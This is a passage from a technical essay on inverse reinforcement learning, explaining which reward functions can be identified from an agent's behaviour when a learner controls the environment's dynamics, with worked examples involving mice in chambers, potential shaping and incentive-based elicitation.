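An error of ε in each state's reward changes the value of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). A learner that plans with the estimated reward can overrate its chosen policy by this much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2, compared with a total of 10 for an agent that spends all its time in the best state. This guarantee holds for any environment with the same states, including environments the learner has never tried.

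But ε is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst rewards, so one terrible state can make the error large in absolute terms. Suppose that one chamber gives a shock worth −1,000, a second is empty and worth 0, and a third contains cheese worth 1. On the canonical scale, the empty chamber is at 0.999 and the cheese is at 1. The learner offers the mouse a gamble that leads to the cheese with probability p and to the shock otherwise. The mouse refuses to leave the empty chamber when p is 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and first accepts at the tenth step, when the odds against a shock are 1,023 to 1. A learner that stops after seven steps knows that the cheese chamber is the best, but knows the value of the empty chamber only to within about eight units. In an environment where the mouse cannot reach the shock, the learner could seriously misjudge which trade-offs the mouse would accept between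 the cheese and other chambers. An omnipotent experimenter can easily fix this, since twenty halvings reduce the error to about a millionth of the gap, but the learner has to know that it needs them.

### Known rewards as a measuring unit

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner add known rewards to the agent's own. They have in mind a person who brings the same standards to many tasks. A driver, for instance, may always care about courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, while a particular task adds a reward for parking the car. If θ(s) is the person's own reward in state s and R(s) is the task's, the person maximises θ + R. The learner sets R and wants to find θ.

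The learner can now keep the same simple environment throughout. It picks any state as a reference, makes it inescapable and sets both θ and R to zero there. Setting θ to zero in one state only fixes the constant that behaviour can never reveal. In every other state, the agent can either stay or move to the reference state. Staying brings θ(s) + R(s) at every step and leaving brings nothing, so the agent leaves only if

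θ(s) + R(s) ≤ 0.

Each demonstration therefore shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s), so the learner can run a binary search for every θ(s) at once by choosing a separate added reward for each state. Amin and colleagues assume that every θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, so eight demonstrations reduce each range from 2 to 2/256, which is less than 0.01. The general bound is O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. Any state can serve as the reference without a tournament, so the bound does not depend on the number of states. This result requires the learner to choose the tasks, because a task set by someone else may give information about only one state.

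Adding rewards also lets the learner recover the scale of the agent's rewards. An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and one with (2, 4, 6, 8) behave identically in every environment without added rewards. Suppose the learner takes the first state as the reference and fines the agent for each step spent in the second. The first agent leaves the second state once the fine exceeds 1, while the other stays as long as the fine is below 2. The learner can therefore measure the agent's rewards in the same units as the rewards it adds.

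Amin and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to an additive constant. Suppose that θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and let the task reward, which is added to the agent's own, be −θ′. An agent with reward θ′ then gets a total of zero in every state, so every policy is optimal for it. An agent with reward θ gets θ − θ′, which is lower in some state i than in some other state j. If each agent can either stay in i forever or move permanently to j, staying is optimal for the agent with θ′ but not for the agent with θ, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

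This method also identifies an agent whose own reward is constant, which the 2016 algorithm could not do. Such an agent leaves a state if there is even the smallest fine for staying and stays if there is even the smallest bonus, so the learner finds that every state is worth the same as the reference.

Amin and colleagues remark that a slightly more complex proof covers a learner who changes only the environment, and refer to the earlier paper. However, the algorithm in that paper leaves the reward's scale unknown and needs more environments as the number of states grows. Adding rewards avoids both problems, but requires the agent to add them to its own reward one for one. If the learner pays in money, a payment of 1 must be worth the same to the agent in every state, and a payment of 2 must be worth exactly twice as much. The learner also needs to know a limit on θ in advance, or must first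 find one by doubling the fine or bonus until the agent changes its choice.

### What both proofs assume

Both proofs assume that the reward depends only on the state. If the mouse had to press a stiff lever to take the gamble, the learner would mistake its dislike of the lever for a liking for the chamber it was in. Rewards that depend on the whole transition are even harder to recover, because potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. The reward must also stay the same across environments, so the mouse has to value chamber A equally in all the layouts.

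The agent must be a strict optimiser, because the search by halving never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the agent mistakenly turned down the first gamble in the state worth 2, the learner would look for p* between 0.5 and 1. Even if every later choice were correct, the search would close in on 0.5 instead of 1/3. The options also get closer in value as the search goes on. In the seventh environment, the agent must choose a gamble worth 2.008 per step over a certain 2.

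The learner must see what the agent would do in every state. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the 2017 setting as one where the learner can set any task and has full information about the expert's policy. Formally, Amin and colleagues require only the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state, which is slightly less information. But the agent starts in a random state other than the reference, so these shares show what it does in each of those states. If the share for a state is zero, the agent leaves that state at once whenever it starts there. A learner who saw only single runs would again need many of them.

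Finally, the learner and the agent must both know the dynamics. Suppose the true probability of reaching the best state is 3/4, but the mouse believes it is 1/2. In a chamber whose canonical reward is 0.6, the mouse will stay, and the learner will wrongly conclude that the chamber is worth at least 0.75. The mouse therefore has to learn the odds in each new environment before the learner can infer rewards from its choices. In general, the learner cannot tell from those choices alone whether the mouse has learned the odds, because different transition probabilities can lead to the same optimal actions for every reward that depends on state and action, as Batra (2026) proved in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*.

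## What stays hidden whatever dynamics the learner chooses?

Some differences between rewards never show in behaviour, even if the learner can impose any dynamics. How much stays hidden depends on the reward's inputs. Very little does if the reward depends only on the state, but if it depends on the whole transition (the state, the action and the next state), at least one number remains unknown for every state.

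### Rewards that depend only on the state

A strict optimiser's behaviour never reveals the scale of a state-only reward or a constant added to it. Amin and Singh prove that this behaviour can reveal everything else. For any two rewards with different canonical forms, they construct an environment in which the optimal policies differ. The environment has two actions, and each has the same effect from every state. The agent's current action therefore doesn't affect what it can do later, so it always picks the action with the higher expected reward in the next state, whatever its discount factor.

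The mouse has rewards (1, 0, 2) for chambers A, B and C. A second mouse with rewards (0, 1, 2) has a different worst chamber. If one action leads to A and the other to B, the first mouse always chooses A and the second always chooses B. A third mouse with rewards (2, 0, 1) has a different best chamber. Given a choice between A and C, it chooses A, while the first mouse chooses C. A fourth mouse with rewards (1.5, 0, 2) has the same best and worst chambers as the first but likes A more. The learner can distinguish these two by offering a choice between A and a gamble that leads to C with probability 0.6 and to B otherwise. The gamble is worth 1.2 to both mice, so the first takes it and the fourth goes to A.

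This proof compares sets of optimal policies, but a learner sees only one policy from each set. Suppose the two mice have rewards (0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 2), and the learner offers them A or B. The first mouse is indifferent, so it may choose A every time, as the second does. The learner can distinguish them by offering a choice that leaves neither mouse indifferent, such as A or a gamble that leads to C with probability 1/4 and to B otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 to both mice, so the first takes it and the second chooses A.

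If the agent is entropy-regularised and the learner knows λ, the learner can also recover the scale of the rewards. In environments of this design, the log-odds of the agent's two actions equal the difference in expected reward on arrival, divided by λ. The learner can therefore measure every difference in reward between states, and only the constant stays hidden. If λ is unknown, the scale stays hidden too, because doubling both λ and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

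### Potential shaping

Rewards for whole transitions leave more room for ambiguity. Let Φ, the potential, assign a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics, as Skalse (2025) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

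The proof adds up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two terms cancel. After n steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain. The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, because γ is below one and the potentials are bounded on a finite set of states. Shaping therefore changes the total discounted reward of every path from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

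This calculation does not depend on the dynamics, which determine how probable each path is but not how much shaping adds to its return. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s₀) from every policy's value at s₀, and the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

At γ = 0.9, shaping turns the income reward (1 for every step that ends in C) into the entry reward (10 for entering C, −10 for leaving it) if the potential is 10 in C and 0 in B. The totals for a few paths are:

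| Path | Income reward | Entry reward |
|---|---|---|
| B, then C for ever | 10 | 10 |
| B, C, then B for ever | 1 | 1 |
| C for ever | 10 | 0 |
| C, then B for ever | 0 | −10 |
| C, B, then C for ever | 9 | −1 |

Paths from B have the same total under both rewards. Paths from C are all worth 10 less under the entry reward, so the mouse ranks them in the same order. If the learner makes the floor slippery or moves a door, some of these paths become more likely or impossible, but their totals do not change.

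Shaping also leaves the behaviour of an entropy-regularised agent unchanged. The bonus for randomness depends only on the action probabilities, so shaping still shifts each policy's total, including the bonus, by −Φ(s₀). In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that shaping changes neither this agent's behaviour nor that of a Boltzmann-rational agent. The Boltzmann-rational agent also chooses by the softmax formula, but applies it to ordinary Q-values, which don't include the bonuses.

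Therefore, no experiment with a fixed discount factor can determine whether the mouse likes being in C or arriving there. This doesn't affect predictions of the mouse's behaviour while the discount factor stays the same, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour under any dynamics.

### Does anything else stay hidden?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a term F(s, a, s′) is not potential shaping, adding it changes the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

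We can see why by adding F to a reward of zero. Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, so F is harmless only if every policy is also optimal for F alone. All actions in a state must then be equally good in every environment. If two actions both lead to x, this requires F to pay the same for both. F therefore cannot depend on the action, and we can write it as F(s, x). Now let one action lead to x from every state and another lead to y from every state. If V is the value that F gives each state in this environment, then for every s

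V(s) = F(s, x) + γV(x) = F(s, y) + γV(y).

So F(s, x) − F(s, y) is the same for every s. Since this holds for any x and y, F must be the sum of a part u(s) for the state the agent leaves and a part w(x) for the state it enters. The first equality then gives V(x) − V(y) = u(x) − u(y), and the second gives w(x) − w(y) = −γ[u(x) − u(y)]. It follows that w is −γu plus some constant c, and

F(s, x) = u(s) − γu(x) + c.

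This is shaping with potential −u, plus a constant. The constant is also shaping, with potential c/(γ − 1) in every state.

The argument also applies to the entropy-regularised agent. Two rewards give this agent the same policy in an environment only if their difference, used as a reward, makes all actions in each state equally good. If this holds under all dynamics, the difference must be potential shaping. So if λ is known, only potential shaping stays hidden.

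The strict optimiser can hide more than shaping and scale. Skalse's thesis gives an example that we can translate into a chamber with a lever. Under one reward function, pressing the lever gives 1 if the mouse then stays in A and 0.5 if it moves to B. The other function swaps these values, and both give zero for everything else. In any given environment the odds of each outcome are fixed, so a press has a fixed average reward. If the lever can lead to A or B, this average is positive under both functions, and the mouse does best by pressing as often and as early as it can. Otherwise the average is zero under both, and all policies are equally good. The two functions therefore rank all policies identically under all dynamics, even though shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other.

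This does not contradict the converse, which concerns terms that are harmless when added to any reward. The difference between the two lever rewards is harmless when added to the first, but not when added to every reward.

Skalse also proves that only shaping and positive scaling would stay hidden if the agent could choose between any two lotteries over whole paths from the same starting state. A learner who controls the dynamics cannot offer all of those choices. It can set the probability of each outcome of a lever press, but it cannot let the mouse choose between the two outcomes of one press. Skalse does not establish exactly which rewards give the same ranking of policies under all dynamics. If the mouse were entropy-regularised, the learner could distinguish the two lever rewards, because the mouse's action probabilities would reveal the average reward of a press.

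### What control over the dynamics removes

Behaviour in a single environment leaves a further ambiguity that the learner can remove by experiment. S′-redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues call it, changes the rewards for different next states in any way that preserves the expected reward of each action. Suppose the floor in B is slippery, so a step right reaches C half the time and leaves the mouse in B half the time. One reward function gives 1 for reaching C and 0 for slipping, and another gives −1 for reaching C and 2 for slipping. A step right has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so the mouse behaves identically. On a dry floor, where the step always succeeds, its reward is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

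Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution together account for everything that stays hidden in a single environment when the agent is entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational. With three chambers and two actions, 18 possible transitions each have their own reward. The policy determines only three independent numbers, which leaves 15 free, 12 from redistribution and three from shaping. A learner who can impose any dynamics can eliminate the 12 from redistribution, but the three from shaping remain, including the harmless constant.

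The 12 matter a great deal for prediction. Suppose that the learner has seen only one environment and the dynamics then change. Skalse and colleagues show that, whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions in each state whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function consistent with the old behaviour produces exactly those values. This holds even if the probabilities have changed only slightly, because the rewards for individual next states can be as large as we like. Data from the old environment alone cannot rule out this worst case, though a learner with good reason to expect moderate rewards would do better.

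For the strict optimiser in a single environment, the hidden family is larger still. Skalse and colleagues describe it by letting each state's value be any number. A reward is then consistent with the behaviour if it makes the optimal actions in each state worth exactly that state's value and all other actions worth less. This assumes that the learner sees every optimal action. If the agent shows only some of them, even more rewards fit.

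### Rewards that depend on the state and the action

In a fixed environment, a learner loses nothing by replacing a reward for transitions with one for states and actions. As Cao and colleagues point out, it can average the reward over the possible next states. When the dynamics change, that average can change too, so the two kinds of reward are no longer interchangeable.

Suppose the mouse gets 10 for stepping right in B. If this is a reward for entering C, the mouse no longer gets it when the learner shuts the door. If it is a reward for the action itself, the mouse still gets 10 each time it pushes against the closed door. Suppose the income reward and the entry reward are both rewards for actions, and the learner shuts the doors on both sides of B. Neither action can move the mouse, so only the immediate rewards affect its choice. Stepping right gives 1 under the income reward and 10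 under the entry reward, and stepping left gives nothing under either. With λ = 1, the mouse pushes right 73 per cent of the time under the income reward and more than 99.99 per cent under the entry reward, so the learner can detect the shaping that it could not detect with the door open.

The formula of Cao and colleagues for the consistent rewards shows why. For two rewards on states and actions to give the same policy, their difference must have the form

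γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping term contains the transition probabilities, so for a given potential Φ it changes when the learner changes them, but the theory assumes that the reward stays fixed. A different potential may produce the same term under the new dynamics, so two environments do not always suffice, and a later section gives the test. Over all dynamics, however, the argument for transitions applies, and the difference between two rewards that explain the same behaviour must be a fixed case of shaping. If that difference does not depend on s′, Φ must be the same everywhere. For the entropy-regularised agent, the reward is then determined up to a constant.

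The gain comes entirely from assuming that the reward does not depend on where the action leads. Skalse and colleagues caution that this assumption may or may not be warranted. It is plausible when the reward reflects the effort of pressing a lever or the price a customer pays on ordering, but wrong when a mouse steps right because there is cheese in C. A learner who made the assumption about the mouse would wrongly expect it to keep pushing at the closed door.

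For the strict optimiser, rewards for actions can stay hidden in a way that rewards for states cannot, because a learner can force the mouse into a bad state but cannot force it to take a bad action. Suppose that each chamber has one harmless lever and one that gives a shock, and that the shocks differ in strength. Wherever the learner makes the levers lead, the mouse can avoid every shock by pressing the harmless ones, and it has nothing to gain elsewhere by taking a shock. It therefore never takes one, and the learner cannot find out which shock is worst.

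If some chambers also offer food, the learner can use access to them to induce the mouse to accept a shock, but this incentive is limited when the discount factor is fixed. With γ = 0.9, moving from the worst chamber to the best is worth at most nine times the difference between the best rewards per step available in the two. The mouse will refuse any shock whose penalty exceeds this limit, so the learner cannot determine its exact size. The entropy-regularised mouse presses every lever now and then, but presses a lever less often the stronger its shock, so the learner can infer the shock sizes from its behaviour.

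### Changing the discount factor

The terms of potential shaping cancel only if the agent discounts at the rate in the formula. Suppose that the learner shapes a reward with γ₁ and the agent discounts with γ₂. Along a path, the extra terms now add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …].

The second part has the same effect as an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s) for each arrival in state s. For the entry reward, with γ₁ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 in C, a mouse with γ₂ = 0.5 behaves as if each arrival in C gave a reward of 4 on top of the income of 1. This is why the less patient entropy-regularised mouse stepped right much more often under the entry reward than under the income reward.

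A strict optimiser heads for C in both cases, so the learner needs to offer an alternative. Suppose chamber A gives a reward of 2 for every step that ends there, and the mouse starts in B. With γ = 0.9, settling in A is worth 20 and settling in C is worth 10 under either reward, so the mouse goes to A. With γ = 0.5, A is worth 4, while C is worth 2 under the income reward and 10 under the entry reward. The mouse therefore goes to A under the income reward and to C under the entry reward.

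Skalse proves in the thesis that some rewards that agree at γ₁ have different optimal policies at γ₂, however close the two discount factors are, provided that the agent's actions have some influence on where it goes. A large enough potential makes up for a small difference between the discount factors, so a learner who observes the agent at only one has no guarantee about which policies are optimal at another. But the same fact helps a learner who can observe the agent at both. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two discount factors can identify an entropy-regularised agent's reward for states and actions up to a constant. However, control over the dynamics does not automatically include control over the discount factor.

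The table shows what stays hidden when the learner knows λ and can impose any dynamics, but the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor can also vary, the shaping in the last column reduces to a constant.

| The reward depends on | Strict optimiser | Entropy-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|
| the state | positive scale and a constant | a constant |
| the state and the action | positive scale and a constant; also the exact rewards of actions too bad ever to take | a constant |
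| the whole transition | positive scale and potential shaping; more for some rewards, with the full extent unknown | potential shaping |

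## Is it realistic to assume that the learner controls the environment?

Amin and Singh themselves call their omnipotent experimenter unrealistic, and in the second half of their paper they restrict the learner to a fixed list of environments. But they defend the weaker assumption that a learner can watch the same agent in several environments, as a psychologist can with a mouse. Amin and colleagues say that their 2017 result also relies on "a strong assumption", namely that the learner may choose any tasks.

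Later authors have repeated the criticism in other forms. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, list the 2016 paper among works that use extra data or assumptions to shrink the set of consistent rewards, and call the setting without either "more challenging and realistic". Villin and colleagues write that in practice demonstrations are costly and only a fixed set of dynamics is available. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say their own work is limited by needing at least two sufficiently different environments, even though the learner does not have to control them.

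These criticisms mix doubts about whether anyone could build the environments, whether anyone should be allowed to, what it would cost, and whether the agent's reward would stay the same throughout.

### Dynamics that nobody can build

Amin and Singh's algorithm requires the learner to be able to connect any two states directly, create states that the agent cannot leave, and choose the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Whether this is possible depends on the states. If they are three boxes, a laboratory could do all of this with motorised doors and a gate that sends the mouse left or right at random. If they include the mouse's age, this is impossible because an experimenter cannot make an old mouse young again.

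A large maze lies somewhere in between. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the learner can only put up walls in a grid of 10 by 10 squares, so it cannot make a step from a bottom corner lead to a top corner. It could still run the first round of the tournament by walling the grid into 50 cells of two squares each. With four such layouts, it could compare every square with each of its neighbours. But only 180 of the 4,950 pairs of squares are neighbours, and the first-round winners are often not next to each other.

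The learner can compare distant squares by building a corridor between them. As in the earlier grid maze, an agent on y leaves for a better square x, m steps away, only if R(y) ≤ γ^(m−1) R(x), so a longer corridor makes x less attractive, just as a lower p does with a gamble. In Amin and Singh's simulations, γ is 0.8, one square is worth 10 and five others are worth 1. An agent on one of those five would leave for the best square if the corridor were 11 steps long, but stay if it were 12. The learner could conclude that the lesser square is worth between 8.6 and 10.7 per cent of the best one. This is useful, but the learner has to know γ and that the corridor itself is worth nothing. The precision is also limited, because each extra step lowers the threshold by a fifth.

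The learner cannot identify some rewards, however it arranges the walls. Suppose the door between A and B is welded shut in every available layout. The learner can find out how B compares with C, but not how either compares with A. Villin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an entropy-regularised agent whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. When a learner uses the inferred reward to plan for a new environment, the bound on its loss has two parts. One part roughly halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. The other is a bias that more demonstrations do not reduce. It comes from combinations of weights that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones.

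The bias is zero for every environment on the list, so a learner who only has to predict what the mouse will do behind welded doors does not need to know about A. The gap matters when the agent may later face dynamics that the learner could not produce. For example, a bank wants to know how its savers would react to a financial crisis, but it cannot stage one to find out.

### Gambles with the worst state

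In the second stage of the algorithm, an agent that takes a gamble and loses must stay in the worst state forever. If the rewards are spread evenly between the worst and the best, agents accept half of the gambles and lose half of those they accept. So if the learner has to play out all of the roughly 7,000 gambles needed for 1,000 states, about 1,750 end with an agent locked in the worst state.

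The confinement does not have to be permanent, however. Suppose that every option lasts T steps, after which the experimenter returns the agent to the same starting place, worth V₀. Staying in s is then worth

R(s)(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T V₀,

and the gamble is worth the same expression with p R_max + (1 − p) R_min in place of R(s). The common terms cancel, so the agent is indifferent at the same p* as before. An hour in each chamber works as well as a lifetime, provided that the choice binds the agent for the whole hour and that the last minute is as good or bad as the first.

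The learner can also avoid using the worst state in the gamble by choosing two moderate states, which let it measure every state that lies between them. The agent always takes the gamble if a state is worse than both and always refuses if it is better than both, so the learner finds out only that such a state is worse or better than the two. Adding known rewards, as Amin, Jiang and Singh do, replaces the gamble with a fine or a bonus. But the agent must still start in every state, including the worst, for the learner to find out what payment would keep it there.

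So an experimenter can measure the middle of the scale fairly well, but not the extremes. Behaviour can show how bad death or ruin is to a person only if the person's choices affect a real chance of it. People make some choices like this in ordinary life, for example when they accept dangerous jobs for higher wages, which economists study. But the labour market sets the odds in those cases, and the learner has no control over them.

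### Building environments and watching agents

The algorithm uses 27 environments for 1,000 states, which is not prohibitive. If a mouse needed a week to get used to each layout, getting through all 27 would take about half a year. The learner must also observe roughly 9,000 separate choices, which is a bigger problem.

Villin and colleagues consider it natural to let the learner choose the dynamics whenever changing the environment is easier than collecting demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can easily change the position, mass or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly note that methods from ordinary reinforcement learning may improve their training environments over thousands of rounds because an artificial trainee is easy to run, whereas a learner with a human demonstrator typically has a handful of rounds.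 They concede that building environments can be laborious too, so their method lets the learner choose from a new, smaller batch in each round instead of requiring the whole collection in advance.

Observing the agent's whole policy is even harder. Amin and colleagues point out that a demonstration cannot realistically show what the agent would do in states it cannot reach. Steinhardt and Evans worry that a learner may have only short-term data on each person. Rohin Shah, introducing their essay in a series on value learning, notes that this would not be a problem if the learner had the person's entire policy. But controlling the dynamics does not give the learner that policy. An experimenter who could set a 30-year-old's future pension would still have to wait decades to observe how that person lives on a small one.

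A learner with a limited number of observations usually cannot fully identify the reward function. Its choice of environments still matters, and matters more with ten observations than with 9,000.

### Does the reward stay the same?

All of these results assume that the reward stays fixed while the dynamics change. This is plausible for the broad aims Amin and colleagues have in mind, such as staying healthy, staying solvent and keeping within the law. But the reward for being in a particular place may well change. For example, shutting the door between B and C also makes B darker, and mice like dark, enclosed places. If the mouse then settles in B, the learner will mistake the reward for being in the dark for a reward for being in B itself.

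The learner could define the states more finely and give "B with the door open" and "B with the door shut" separate rewards. But observing several environments is informative only because they share the same reward. If every new layout has its own states, each reward appears in only one environment, and the original ambiguity remains.

A better description sometimes solves the problem. If a learner treats "having money" as rewarding in itself, the reward disappears in a place with no shops. Attaching the reward to food and shelter instead lets it stay fixed while the value of money changes with the dynamics, as it should under the theory.

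A learner can sometimes find evidence that the reward has changed. Suppose the mouse prefers A to B in one layout, B to C in another and C to A in a third. The only fixed reward that fits all three choices is one that values A, B and C equally. A learner who is confident that the mouse is not indifferent between them can conclude that some assumption has failed, although not which one. Amin and Singh's algorithm would never discover this, because it never sets up such a circle of comparisons, and every possible answer in its binary search is compatible with the earlier ones. It therefore returns a list of rewards whether or not a fixed reward exists. A careful experimenter would use a few extra environments to repeat old comparisons in new layouts.

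The most damaging objection is that the reward may change with the layout, because giving the learner more control over the environment does not answer it. If the reward does change, even a perfect measurement of it in one layout is a poor guide to behaviour in the next, and predicting that behaviour was the main reason to learn the reward.

### How much control do real settings give?

In driving, the learner can choose among environments but can't design them. Amin and Singh suggest asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, and Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest varying the car, location and time of day. These changes do alter the dynamics. For example, the same turn of the wheel moves a car differently on ice than on gravel. But no terrain lets the driver choose between staying put and a lottery over two other locations.

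Moving objects or adding obstacles gives the learner somewhat more control, often with little effort or expense. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a maze that has three goal squares and patches of lava. The agent always walks to the nearest goal, so a learner who watches it repeatedly in one maze discovers only that goal. With three mazes, each chosen based on the agent's earlier paths, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava.

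A company that runs a website has more control than either. Amin and Singh mention a marketer who wants to know how much a visitor values various offers. The company decides which page each click opens and can show offers at random with any probabilities it chooses. Visitors make real choices, and a bad outcome does them very little harm. However, their choices reveal only what they want from the website.

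Simulators and questionnaires allow nearly any dynamics, but choices made in them have no real consequences. Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators, in which an experimenter can vary the road conditions. A crash there does not hurt the driver, who may take risks they would avoid on a real road. The learner then recovers a reward for simulated driving, and the experimenter has to argue separately that it also applies to real driving.

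In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) assume complete control of this kind. They have in mind a robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments and asks clients questions to find out how much risk they will accept. In the simplest version, each environment is a choice between two random losses. For example, one option might be an even chance of losing £500 and the other a one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000. A client who judges options by the average loss in the worst tenth of cases compares £500 with £1,000 and picks the first. A client who uses the average over the worst half compares £500 with £200 and picks the second, so one answer is enough to tell these two clients apart.

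Cheng and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, such a separating question exists for any two different attitudes on a finite list. They assume that the client's true attitude is on the list, and they tested their method only on simulated clients. The questions avoid the problem of stakes, because nobody loses £1,000 by answering. But the adviser needs to know how clients will behave when they lose £1,000, and the proof assumes that they will behave as they answered.

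In economics and finance, by contrast, the stakes are real but the learner often has no control over the environment. Rolland and colleagues point out that a learner does not need several agents or a laboratory if one agent's environment changes over time while its reward stays the same. Their example is a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. If these swings become larger, the firm faces new dynamics, and the learner can see how it adapts. The learner can use only the changes that happen to occur, and sometimes there are hardly any, as with Denmark's car tax. Even many changes do not reveal the whole reward if the agent's actions have no effect on part of the state, such as the firm's productivity.

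Artificial agents that act in simulations are the one case in which the omnipotent experimenter is close to realistic, since the simulator is the environment where they normally act. Villin and colleagues tested their method on such an agent in 100 random mazes of 49 squares, each with the same three goals. The agent was an entropy-regularised policy computed from a reward they chose, so the experiment did not discover an unknown goal. Their method often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When the rest of such a maze was open, the agent chose all its actions equally often, which showed that the squares it could reach were all worth the same. The selection rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues generally avoids unsolvable environments, because acting on a mistaken reward estimate loses almost no reward in them.

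For people and animals, the theorem describes a limit on what behaviour can reveal, but nobody could follow it in full as a procedure. Weakening the theorem doesn't help if the reward changes with the layout, or if the learner needs to know the value of outcomes it isn't allowed to impose, even as a risk. Physical limits and cost are less serious. They leave the learner with few possible environments and few observations, so it has to work out which environments are worth using.

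## How should a learner with limited control choose its environments?

A learner with limited control may only be able to open or shut a few doors, choose from a list of test tracks, or pay the agent for some kinds of behaviour. It should avoid environments in which it can already predict what the agent will do. Among the remaining environments, the best choice depends on whether the learner wants to learn the reward function itself or to avoid serious mistakes when it acts on what it has learned.

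### Learning from responses to incentives

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, worked on this problem before Amin and Singh did, but for a different purpose. Their "interested party" wants to change what an agent does, and learns only as much about the agent's reward as that requires. Their example is a child who leaves school for home, stops at the park and stays there. The parents can offer extra rewards in some places, such as money for a snack on the way home, but their budget is limited and they are not allowed to punish. They do not know how much the child likes the park, so they cannot tell which offer would work.

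Zhang and Parkes consider direct questions about preferences intrusive and prone to error, so in their method, active indirect elicitation, the parents learn from the child's responses to offers. The parents first use Ng and Russell's inequalities to find every reward function under which the child's present behaviour is optimal. They then guess one for which some affordable offer would lead to behaviour they prefer, and make that offer. If the child does something else, the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour supplies more inequalities because it must be optimal for the child's own reward plus the offer. If the child responds as predicted, the parents keep the offer as their best so far and check whether any reward function that is still possible would allow a better one. They stop when none does.

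The procedure always ends, because the parents only make offers that would put the desired behaviour ahead of the alternatives by a fixed margin. Because of this margin, each failed offer rules out a small cube of rewards around the guess. But the number of cubes can be huge. With 16 states and a thousand distinguishable values for each reward, there are 10⁴⁸.

A companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), reduces this number for the simpler problem of inducing a particular policy. The learner guesses the centroid (centre of mass) of the rewards still possible. Any flat cut that discards the centroid discards at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of their volume, so the number of rounds grows only with the number of states times the logarithm of the precision. In the same example, this gives about 240 rounds.

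In simulations of the walk home with up to 16 places, the best guessing rule needed fewer than seven rounds on average. It picked rewards far from the edges of the possible set, together with offers that had a wide margin. Few rounds were enough because the parents do not need to learn the whole reward function. They can ignore the remaining ambiguity once no reward still in the set would allow a better offer.

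The companion paper extends the method to an interested party that changes the dynamics or the available actions. The agent's reward is still the only unknown in the inequalities, so each response narrows down the reward in the same way. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* later presented a broader framework and illustrated it with linear programming.

Zhang and Parkes assume that the agent treats each offer as if no others will follow. But a child who notices that ignoring small offers brings larger ones has a reason to hold out for them. Zhang and Parkes report that a simple rule can still teach a strategic agent the desired policy if the agent is patient enough and the policy is within the budget. The same concern applies to every method in which the learner's next choice depends on the agent's last response.

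### When incentives alone are enough

Amin and colleagues considered a learner that can add any task rewards but cannot change the dynamics. In their other result, described earlier, the learner also chose a convenient environment, in which the agent could always either stay where it was or move to a reference state. When the learner cannot choose the dynamics, the agent may have far fewer options.

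Each policy determines the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state. The agent's total reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The learner can therefore learn something by offering extra reward only if the agent can change the shares. A mouse in a chamber with both doors shut has the same shares whatever it does, so extra reward doesn't change its behaviour. If only the door between A and B is shut, the mouse can divide its time between B and C in different ways, but it can't change how long it spends in A. The learner then can't find out what A is worth, however much extra reward it offers for time there.

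Amin and colleagues measure this with a number called the spread. They drop one reference state, which removes the constant that behaviour never reveals, and subtract the average list from each of the others. The spread is the amount by which the results vary in the direction where they vary least. (Formally, it is the smallest singular value of the matrix with these lists as columns.) If the spread is zero, some combination of rewards has no effect on which policy is best, and the learner may never recover it. If the spread is positive, there is a sequence of task rewards that determines every state's reward to within

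ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread,

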